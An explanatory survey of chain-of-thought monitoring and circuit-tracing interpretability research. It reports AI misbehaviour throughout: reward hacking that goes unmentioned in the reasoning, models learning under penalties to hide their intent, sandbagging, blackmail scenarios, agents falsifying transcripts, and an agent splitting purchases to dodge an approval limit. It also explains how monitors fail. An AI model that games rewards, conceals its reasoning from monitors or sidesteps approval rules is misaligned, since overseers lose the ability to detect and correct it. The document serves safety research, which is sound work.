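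Without the chain of thought, a monitor would have had to infer the edit's purpose from the edited code. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitors did substantially better with the reasoning than with actions and final answers alone, in almost every setting the company studied.

### Why models write down what they are doing

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why monitoring can work. The first is necessity. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. In the usual design, the transformer, each token comes from one pass through a fixed number of layers, and within a pass information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To build on a result from a late layer, the model has to write it down and read it again. A network with 100 layers can't do a task of 1,000 steps in a single pass if each step depends on the one before,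 so it has to use the text as working memory.

This argument shows that some of the information must be in the text, but not that people can understand it. A model could use words with private meanings, but models learn to write from human text and mostly keep using words in the ordinary way.

The second reason is propensity, meaning that models often write down their intentions even when they don't need to, in phrases as plain as "Let's hack". Developers usually train reasoning models by outcome supervision, which ignores the chain of thought, so a model isn't penalized for stating its intentions there. But training has already pushed models to make their answers to users look helpful and harmless.

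Propensity is the weaker protection because it is only a habit, which later training could remove. Necessity is stronger but covers only difficult tasks. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. Deleting a company's backups, for instance, may take one command and little reasoning.

### How often models mention a hint

*Lie to Me* (2026) describes early experiments that tested the faithfulness of Claude models' reasoning by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. If a model gives the same answer after someone corrupts a step that the answer supposedly depends on, the model probably didn't use that step to reach the answer.

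The hint test looks for omissions instead. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sets it out as follows.

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question, and chooses B, say.
2. The researchers ask again, adding a hint toward a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. They keep only the questions on which the model switches to the hinted answer.
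4. They check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version in 2025, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. They used six kinds of hint, from a professor's opinion to an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorized access. Claude mentioned the hints it used 25 percent of the time on average, and R1 did so 39 percent of the time. The chains of thought that left the hint out were longer on average than the ones that included it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

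The same team also trained models on questions where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward. The models learned to exploit the hint on more than 99 percent of questions, but in most of these settings they mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time. A monitor that relied on the models mentioning the hint would have missed nearly all of the exploitation there. These models are old by now, but the finding still shows that a long, sensible-looking explanation can leave out what decided the answer.

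*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues in reply that a chain of thought can be faithful without naming the hint, because leaving something out is different from giving a false account. The professor's opinion might lead the model to consider C first and find a decent argument for it. The chain of thought would then contain the argument that produced the answer and omit only the reason the model considered C first.

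*Thought Branches* (2025) examined this possibility by *resampling*, or cutting a chain of thought partway and letting the model continue from there many times. Some of the chains came from questions with a hint that the model never mentioned. When the researchers removed the hint and had the model continue these chains, the hint's influence persisted. It had built up gradually through many small choices of what to consider and how to weigh it. The influence passed through the text, but a monitor searching for one telltale sentence would have missed it.

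Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a more far-reaching reply in 2025. They distinguished a chain of thought that rationalizes a decision the model could have made without it from one that performs the computation. A model can use a hint that names option C without writing anything down. But the hint could instead give the position of the right option as the remainder when the third prime after 200 is divided by 4. A model that can't do this in one pass has to write down 211, 223 and 227, then the remainder 3, and a monitor can see what it is doing. When Emmons and colleagues repeated earlier experiments with harder versions of the bad behavior, the models did expose their reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) summarizes the finding by saying that on sufficiently difficult tasks the chain of thought becomes a necessary part of the computation.

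This seems right as an answer to the hint test, which gives little evidence about misconduct that takes long planning. But a stronger model may find the remainder without writing anything, so as models improve, fewer tasks require them to write out their reasoning.

A chain of thought can also be necessary to different degrees, and *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes four levels rather than just necessary and unnecessary. A model might need to write 3,000 words of reasoning to make a program run faster, but none to leave a security hole in it. Its chain of thought would then be necessary for the task and look harmless, but wouldn't mention the hole. Such reasoning may even mislead the monitor. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when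 the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

### Measuring what a monitor can tell

A chain of thought can be incomplete and still useful, so many researchers now measure *monitorability*, a monitor's ability to predict some property of what a model does. Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI built 24 test environments of three kinds to measure it (*Monitoring Monitorability*, 2025).

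- *Intervention* tests change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and ask whether a monitor can tell from the text why the behavior changed.
- *Process* tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that only certain theorems can solve. The monitor has to say which route the model took.
- *Outcome-property* tests ask the monitor to predict something that researchers can measure independently, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

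The main score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90 percent of cheating and clears 80 percent of honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything catches all the cheating but clears nothing, so it scores zero.

OpenAI found most of the leading reasoning models of late 2025 fairly monitorable, and more so when they reasoned for longer. Developers can therefore often replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, and get similar ability with more text to read. The smaller model needs more computing time or is slightly less capable, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". However, monitorability was very low in a test of whether monitors could detect reasoning about pleasing the user.

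Asking the model a follow-up question, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", also helped the monitor. The reasoning the model wrote before answering helped more than the answer itself, so the models revealed less in their answers than in their reasoning. OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

A developer cannot tell from a low score what went wrong. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) separates three possibilities: the text lacks the relevant information, the text contains it in a form that readers can't easily understand, or the text is clear and the monitor still draws the wrong conclusion. A better monitor can fix the third problem and perhaps the second, but no monitor can recover information that the text lacks. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* offers an inexpensive way to measure the first two, in which a language model rates the text for what the paper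 calls coverage and legibility. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on. The conditions are arranged in order, so the first one that fails shows where monitoring broke down.

### What training does to the text

A developer who finds a plan to cheat in a model's chain of thought might want to penalize the model for writing it. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that under strong supervision of this kind, models can learn to hide their intent and keep misbehaving.

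For example, suppose cheating on a hard task earns a reward of 1 and an honest attempt earns 0.3 on average. To discourage cheating, the developer subtracts 1 whenever the monitor finds a plan to cheat. Cheating openly now earns 0, less than an honest attempt. But cheating without writing about it still earns 1, because the penalty applies only when the model mentions cheating, so training favors cheating without mentioning it.

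This result concerns training pressure. It does not show that models hide their reasoning by default, and a monitor that has no effect on training gives them no direct incentive to do so. But monitoring does conflict somewhat with process supervision, which shapes the text the monitor relies on. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that supervising the reasoning could sometimes be worthwhile, if it made a model much safer and only slightly harder to monitor. They also note that showing the chain of thought to users could backfire, because companies would then face pressure to make it look respectable.

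The pressure can arise by accident. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had unintentionally graded some models' chains of thought during training. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, mostly agreed with this analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that rewards can also reduce monitorability when they fail to capture what developers want. It also mentions the more basic difficulty that the same model writes both the reasoning and the graded answer, so what the model learns about one may carry over to the other.

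Training can also make models easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that training explicitly for this helped in a range of settings, including on models whose monitorability had already declined. This is consistent with Baker's result, because a penalty for alarming text rewards text that looks harmless, while this training aims for text that is informative. It is still unknown whether the gains survive further training or hold in a model that is trying to avoid detection.

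In December 2025 OpenAI saw no material loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning at the scale it was then using, although it had only two training runs to go on. Eleven months later, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), also at OpenAI, reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*. They found that better pretraining (the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict text) and some changes of architecture increased how much models can do without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase how well models control what they write in one. Both abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but the researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they scale.

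GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model of September 2026, fits this expectation. Before its release, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) reported concern that its design would hasten the end of readable reasoning. OpenAI says in the model's system card, which describes its safety tests, that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, a finding based largely on tests that instructed the model to evade them. The company saw no sign of messages concealed in ordinary-looking text, and judged Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the company's warning that a few more declines of this kind would leave it with "significantly reduced confidence in detecting many forms of misaligned behaviors".

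The decline matters most for anyone who wants to treat the absence of warnings from a monitor as proof of safety. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) discusses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. To base such an argument on monitoring, a developer would have to show that the model can't cause a catastrophe with reasoning it never writes down. The paper says this will take significant technical advances.

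### A sentence, a trace or a whole run

Even when the text is faithful, a monitor has to read the right amount of it, because some sentences matter far more to the answer than others. In 2025 Paul Bogdan and colleagues measured this by resampling, comparing the answers a model reached after writing a given sentence with those it reached when it wrote something different at that point.

In one problem that Bogdan and colleagues used, a model had to find how many binary digits it takes to write the hexadecimal number 66666. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20. But 6 is 0110 in binary, and the leading zero doesn't count, so the answer is 19. The model was heading for 20 until it wrote that it could convert the number to decimal and count from there. That decision changed the answer, though the calculation that followed was routine. More generally, they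 found that sentences in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence than sentences in which it calculated.

The sentences that most alarm a reader may have little influence on what the model does. *Thought Branches* studied scenarios in which a model may resort to blackmail, and found that sentences about self-preservation had only a small effect on whether it did. A monitor should still flag such a sentence, but an investigator should not assume that it explains the blackmail.

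A sequence of sentences can also be a problem when no single sentence in it is. Suppose a company requires a manager's approval for any purchase above $10,000, and an agent has to buy 30 laptops at $900 each. The agent writes the following.

| Sentence in the chain of thought | Total ordered so far |
|---|---|
| Thirty new employees need laptops, at $900 each. | $0 |
| Ten of them start on Monday, so I'll order ten laptops first. | $9,000 |
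| Ten more start on Tuesday, so I'll order another ten. | $18,000 |
| The last ten start on Wednesday, so I'll order theirs too. | $27,000 |
| All the laptops are on order, so the task is complete. | $27,000 |

Every sentence is true and every order is below the limit, but together the orders total $27,000 and lack the approval required for a purchase of that size. A monitor that grades one sentence at a time will pass all five, because the violation appears only when the orders are combined. To catch it, the monitor has to add up the orders and compare the total with a rule that isn't in the chain of thought.

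If three agents had each placed one of the orders, reading any one agent's whole trace would not be enough either. The monitor would need the record of the whole run, covering all three agents over several days.

Reading everything may still leave the motive unclear. The agent may have split the purchase to avoid the manager, or it may have followed the start dates. Running the task again with the limit raised to $30,000 is one way to find out. If the agent places a single order, the limit probably made it split the purchase the first time, and the chain of thought left that out, as it might leave out a hint. If it still places three, the stated reason is probably the real one, and the company has a badly written rule. OpenAI's intervention tests use the same logic, but a monitor watching live work usually sees only one run.

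### When a model does the reading

Long runs can produce more text than people can read. In 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of AI agents. According to Hall and Thompson, the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and a message board with about 1.2 million file fragments. METR's small team handed much of the analysis to AI models and spent roughly $400,000 running them.

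Under this arrangement, people can still read and confirm any particular passage, but they rely on a model to summarize the whole and to choose which passages they see. METR warned that its AI readers may have made mistakes that nobody caught, and that it had no protection against deceptive readers. One of the readers, GPT-5.6 Sol, tended to accept without question the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. In the laptop example, such a reader might report that the agent had sensibly matched deliveries to start dates.

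Hall and Thompson measured how reliable AI readers are, using transcripts that people had already labeled. They set the threshold so that readers wrongly flagged 5 percent of the innocent transcripts. The best readers then caught nearly all the cheating on tasks and about 80 percent of cases of *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. Catching more cases meant more false alarms. They concluded that AI readers were very useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but that using them to catch nearly every case was not yet feasible.

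The difficulty is greatest when misconduct is rare. Suppose a company's agents complete a million sessions, and 100 of them involve serious misconduct. A reader with an 80 percent catch rate and a 5 percent false-alarm rate finds 80 of the 100 but also wrongly flags about 50,000 other sessions, so only about one flag in 600 is correct.

A second and a third reader can go over the flagged sessions. If each has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, the false alarms fall from 50,000 to 2,500 and then to 125, while the real cases fall from 80 to 64 and then to 51. People could examine the sessions that are still flagged, but these contain only half of the misconduct. Similar models share mistakes, so in practice more of the false alarms would remain.

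OpenAI's own monitoring has moved in this direction. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, described the system as it was in March. One model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read the actions and reasoning of internal coding agents after each session and sent suspicious cases to people.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the several layers of monitoring the company had by late October. The first layer is probes, which read a model's internal activity rather than its text. The next layers are a model that reviews the agent's work, an agent that investigates, an automated investigation, and finally a human response. The company tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, has people try to defeat it, and audits current traffic. It now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable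 as Astra, while trying not to give the models an incentive to hide what they are doing.

With the probes, the system depends less on the chain of thought, which makes sense if the text is becoming less informative. In *Technical primer* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute also defines monitorability broadly, to include actions, outputs and any other available evidence. It warns that some of the most useful techniques could degrade as AI develops.

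Outsiders can't easily judge how well any of this works. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) notes that AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside AI companies, and that companies often build them from their own internal models. It proposes that independent evaluators work inside a company and test specific claims, including that monitors cover every internal use, that they would detect an agent operating outside the company's control, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted. A pilot with OpenAI has been announced. The claim about trust may be the hardest to test, because an evaluator will probably need another model to check a monitor's verdicts on millions of sessions.

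## Circuit tracing: explaining one answer of a large language model

A chain of thought can leave out whatever decided the answer, so some researchers try to follow the computation inside the model instead. The developer has every number in the network and can use a machine to recheck each multiplication and addition between a question and its answer. But this doesn't explain why the model gave that answer, because a single multiplication has no meaning that a person would recognize. Unlike a written proof, a neural network doesn't come divided into meaningful steps, so researchers have to find the steps before anyone can check them.

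In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton distinguished three kinds of transparency, which concern a model as a whole, its separate parts, and the algorithm that trained it. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation from input to output in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each of its parts has an intuitive explanation. A scoring rule that adds up points for 10,000 facts about a loan applicant is decomposable, because anyone can see how many points each fact is worth, but it is not simulatable, because nobody could do the sum in their head. Lipton also noted that it matters whether people want to follow the whole model or a single prediction. A decision tree with 65,536 end points is too large to take in, yet it may reach any one decision after sixteen questions.

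Large language models are neither simulatable nor decomposable as they stand. With *circuit tracing*, researchers try to divide a model into parts that people can explain, and then describe how those parts produced one answer.

### The indirect-object circuit

The two main kinds of component in most language models are *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and *MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers*, which process the information at each token. A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

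The best-known early example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues. They studied how GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, continues the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model correctly predicts "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues traced this prediction to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

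1. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice.
2. Others reduce the attention that later heads pay to "John".
3. The last heads copy the name that still gets attention, "Mary", to the output.

To test this account, the team replaced the activity of all the heads outside the circuit with average values. The circuit alone kept 87 percent of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". But when the researchers disabled the heads that copy the name, backup heads partly took over. So if disabling a component changes little, that doesn't prove the component was doing nothing. The circuit did worse in a harsher test, in which the team searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently.

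Later tests made the result look less definite. Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that scores like the 87 percent depend heavily on how researchers switch off the rest of the model. Jatin Nainani and colleagues, in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), tested the circuit on sentences in which both names occur twice. The three steps above should fail there, because neither name stands out as the repeated one, but the circuit still found the right name. Wang's team had apparently located the right components, but its summary of what those components do was incomplete.

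### Features instead of neurons

The indirect-object circuit consists mostly of attention heads. MLP layers, which are made of artificial neurons, were harder to analyze because many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them.

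Researchers therefore look for *features*, patterns of activity that each match something a person can recognize, such as the word "digital" or the state of Texas. But Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a feature typically combines a huge number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear response. A circuit that includes them all is too large to study. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) lists long running times and approximation errors among the weaknesses of the automated methods then used to find circuits.

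Dunefsky and colleagues' remedy was the *transcoder*, a second network that learns to imitate an MLP layer using features, only a few of which are active at once. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, extended this approach to whole language models. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model of the time.

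### Building a graph for one prompt

The method produces an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the influences that led a model to output one token. The researchers build it in six steps.

1. They train a transcoder to stand in for all the model's MLP layers. The one for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token.
2. They correct this *replacement model* for the prompt they are studying. Wherever it differs from the original, they add an error term. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one.
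3. They draw a node for every token in the prompt, active feature, error term and likely output. The strength of the arrow from one feature to another is the first feature's activity multiplied by a fixed weight.
4. They prune the graph, keeping the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output.
5. They look at texts in which each remaining feature is active, give it a label, and group similar features by hand.
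6. They return to the original model, suppress or replace a group of features, and see whether the effects match the graph.

The values on the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature receives 6 from one feature, 1 from another, −1 from a third and 2 from an error term. The total is 8, and the researchers can explain all of it except the 2 from the error term.

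After the corrections, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, but this is not evidence that it works in the same way, because the corrections cancel whatever differences there are. Without them, the match is much looser. Ameisen and colleagues tested replacements for a smaller research model on a set of passages from which they had removed the easiest predictions. The best replacement chose the same next token as the original in half of the passages.

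Researchers have to prune the graph because even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Pruning usually removes about nine tenths of the nodes and loses about 20 percent of the explanation. Researchers can choose a simpler graph or a more complete one. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 for completeness, one with 55 nodes scored 0.70, and one with 27 nodes scored 0.58.

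Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". There is also a direct path from Dallas to Austin. To test the intermediate step, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model was using the intermediate step, because a model that had only memorized a link between Dallas and Austin would be unlikely to name California's capital after this change.

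### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition allows a more thorough check, because researchers can test a feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when it is active. For 36 + 59, the graph has two main parallel paths.

| Stage | Path for the rough size | Path for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the numbers | One is near 36, the other near 60 | One ends in 6, the other in 9 |
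| Look up the combination | "Near 36 plus near 60" | "Ends in 6 plus ends in 9" |
| Describe the sum | It is near 92 | It ends in 5 |

The model then combines the two descriptions. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer. (The full graph also has a path of intermediate precision.)

The lookup stage is needed because, as Ameisen and colleagues show, a single feature can't recognize a sum directly. A feature adds a contribution from the first number to one from the second, and becomes active if the total is above zero. Suppose it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The four contributions then add up to more than zero. Since 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, at least one of their totals must also be above zero, so the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. To recognize only sums of 5, the model needs an intermediate layer of features for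 particular combinations, much like a memorized addition table.

The interventions mostly agreed with the graph. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features weakened everything on the last-digit path and left the "near 92" features mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had kept the rough size and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports the claim that the paths are separate, but the graph doesn't reliably predict which wrong answer an intervention will cause.

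The model also uses the "6 plus 9" feature for addition in other contexts. In a list of references, it was active where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998.

They then asked Haiku how it had found 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, and every step is correct, but it does not match the graph, which has no step that carries a 1. The researchers also built a graph for the longer conversation and found the same features there. Haiku's explanation would have passed a step-by-step check, although it does not accurately describe how the model found the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest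 that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

### What the interventions leave untested

Interventions test an attribution graph only coarsely. Ameisen and colleagues usually suppressed several features at once, checked whether the effect went in the expected direction, and reported the range of layers where it was largest. Some agreement is also automatic, because the method holds activity in certain layers at values the researchers have set, so direct effects there must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put the most weight on changes in the model's answer.

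Broader tests gave mixed results. Researchers removed features and measured the effects on other features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences shown in the graph, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When the team made the same change in the original model and in the corrected replacement, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. Single links in a graph are therefore more trustworthy than long chains. Links that are each roughly right can add up to a chain that the original model doesn't use.

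The error terms leave another gap, because nobody can interpret them. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, but the team could not trace why, because nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms. This failure matters because people who try to misuse a model often write unusual prompts.

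The fixed attention patterns hide other mechanisms. Suppose a passage mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". A model predicts "Sally" by attending to the word that followed "Aunt" the first time. The attribution graph contains only an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction and doesn't explain why the model attended to that word. In a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph also left out how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. Later in 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, by Harish Kamath, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues, partly filled this gap by explaining attention in terms of pairs of features.

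A graph can also miss a cause because it normally shows only active features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question. If the question is about a famous person such as Michael Jordan, other features suppress them and the model answers. To explain the answer, a researcher has to know that the "can't answer" features are inactive, but so are tens of millions of others. Lindsey and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing Jordan with an invented name, Michael Batkin.

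Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even these explain only a small part of what the model did. They warned that finding nothing wrong with a model would be only modest evidence of safety, because the method could easily have missed a problem.

### From one prompt to every prompt

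Even a perfect graph explains only one token of one answer, which is far from an account of a whole task. A trained reader can often see the main mechanism in a graph within ten minutes and the overall picture in one or two hours, not counting follow-up experiments. At an hour per token, studying an agent's transcript of a million tokens this way would take one person about 500 years of full-time work, though nobody proposes doing so.

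To describe a model in general, researchers would need connections that hold for every prompt. The replacement model has fixed weights between features, but most are hard to interpret. Many large weights connect features that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. Researchers can filter these out by favoring connections between features that are often active together. But this filter also removes connections that matter because one feature keeps another from becoming active.

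Features are also less general than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. Instead, they found a collection of narrower features, each for certain contexts, that a researcher might have labeled "say 'during'". Even in addition, the team mislabeled features when it had only example texts to go on, and it noticed the mistakes because it could test every sum. Features about refusing a request can't be tested this way, because nobody can list every case.

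At this more general level, the team succeeded most with addition, but addition is a narrow task whose inputs can all be listed. Researchers have come closer to complete accounts only for networks far smaller than Haiku.

### Whether such systems are too complex

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that this difficulty is permanent. They compare language models to other complex systems, such as brains and the weather, whose behavior comes from a vast number of weak interactions and doesn't reduce to a few clean mechanisms. A large model can take up a terabyte, and an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out almost all of it. They also point to the field's record, including Google DeepMind's decision that spring to deprioritize sparse autoencoders, close relatives of transcoders. They recommend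 working from the top down, by finding and learning to control broad patterns of activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, much as meteorologists predict storms without following individual molecules.

Anthropic's own results support part of this. Lindsey and colleagues called "massive complexity" their most consistent finding, and concluded that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully. This is strong evidence that a person couldn't survey a complete account, but weaker evidence against partial accounts, because someone who wants to know whether Haiku carries the 1 when it adds doesn't need the whole graph.

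A complete account might also be useful even if it is long. Seventeen million lines of Lean were too many for anyone to read, but a kernel could check them. Ameisen and colleagues mention in passing that features may one day need to be interpretable only to AI. However, a kernel checks a proof against an exact statement using exact rules, and researchers have neither for a claim such as "this feature represents Texas".

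Others defend the research by comparing it to biology. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, in a joint review by researchers from five organizations, note that the mechanisms of AI models, like those of living things, emerge without anyone designing them. On this view the work is a natural science, and natural sciences are useful long before they are complete. Doctors, for example, used antibiotics successfully without fully understanding any bacterium. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that recent breakthroughs had given interpretability a real chance of success, but that it had to speed up to matter in time because AI was advancing so fast.

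The most optimistic reply is that the difficulty comes partly from the tools. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. In the image model that did most to persuade the field, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Ordinary improvements to the design raised that share to 99 to 100 percent, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, says that people can now understand most neurons even in language models with trillions of parameters.

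If this is right, researchers could study a model directly, without a replacement model and its error terms. But Cammarata presents it as a working hypothesis, and the title of The Information's article, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, calls the research controversial. The hypothesis also answers only half of Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection. Clean neurons would make a model decomposable, in Lipton's terms, but its behavior could still depend on more interactions than anyone can follow.

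### The change of priorities

Two leading teams have since moved away from complete explanation. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure progress. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said one influence was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested. The researchers had suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested and checked whether it behaved worse. They could do this without knowing how the rest of the model worked.

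The DeepMind team also wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models acting over long periods. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, applies this remark to the Hugging Face incident. METR's 91-page report never uses the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". The investigators had no access to the main model, so they relied on what the agents had written. They found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated.

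Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own change in priorities on December 3, 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, the team had shifted toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and toward new ways of describing what models do at a higher level.

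Lindsey gives practical reasons. Anthropic needs to find out why its models have misbehaved, for instance by attacking real computer systems or trying to cover up forbidden actions. Like OpenAI, it also worries that written reasoning will become less informative, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

This is a partial concession to Hendrycks and Hiscott. A complete account has proved as difficult as they predicted, and some of the new work is closer to the top-down approach they recommended. But the team still looks inside models, and it now expects more from tools that translate internal activity into text.

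### Translating activity into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool, which uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first receives the list of numbers that makes up the model's activity at one token and writes a description of it in ordinary language. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction.

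Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that the round trip is necessary because nobody knows what the activity represents, so nobody can grade the description directly. A good reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the activity, but not that each sentence in it is true. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first train them on ordinary summaries and then penalize the first copy if its writing changes too much from how it wrote before. The finished systems recover 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activity.

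Some of the descriptions contain false details. For example, a description for a passage about a dynasty might name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears at several neighboring tokens. They therefore look for repeated themes in the descriptions and confirm anything important by other means.

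An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model kept treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in another language. The researchers could check these examples directly, so the finding doesn't depend on the descriptions being accurate.

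The team also repeated an experiment that Lindsey and colleagues had done with attribution graphs. In the original, Haiku was given a line of verse ending in "grab it". It activated features for "rabbit" before starting the next line, then ended that line with the word. The descriptions of Opus 4.6 suggested that it also planned to use "rabbit". The researchers edited a description to be about a mouse, converted the original and edited versions back into numbers, and added the difference between them to the model's activity. About half the time, the model no longer ended the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common choices.

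The graph for the poem traces a path from the sound of "grab it" to candidate rhymes and then to the last word. A description shows that "rabbit" is present at one point, but not how it got there or whether the model will use it. Although descriptions don't explain the steps, researchers can read them in seconds and produce them for models far larger than Haiku. Simpler tools involve a similar tradeoff. The improved "lens" that Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* uses a single linear calculation at each layer to read out the concepts a model is representing there.

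The descriptions most valuable for safety are of things a model doesn't write down, such as a suspicion that it is being tested, but these are also the hardest to confirm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could only test whether the descriptions varied as expected. The descriptions mentioned testing more often during tests than in ordinary use, and less often once the researchers had made the tests more realistic. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

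## Small networks: proving how well a model performs

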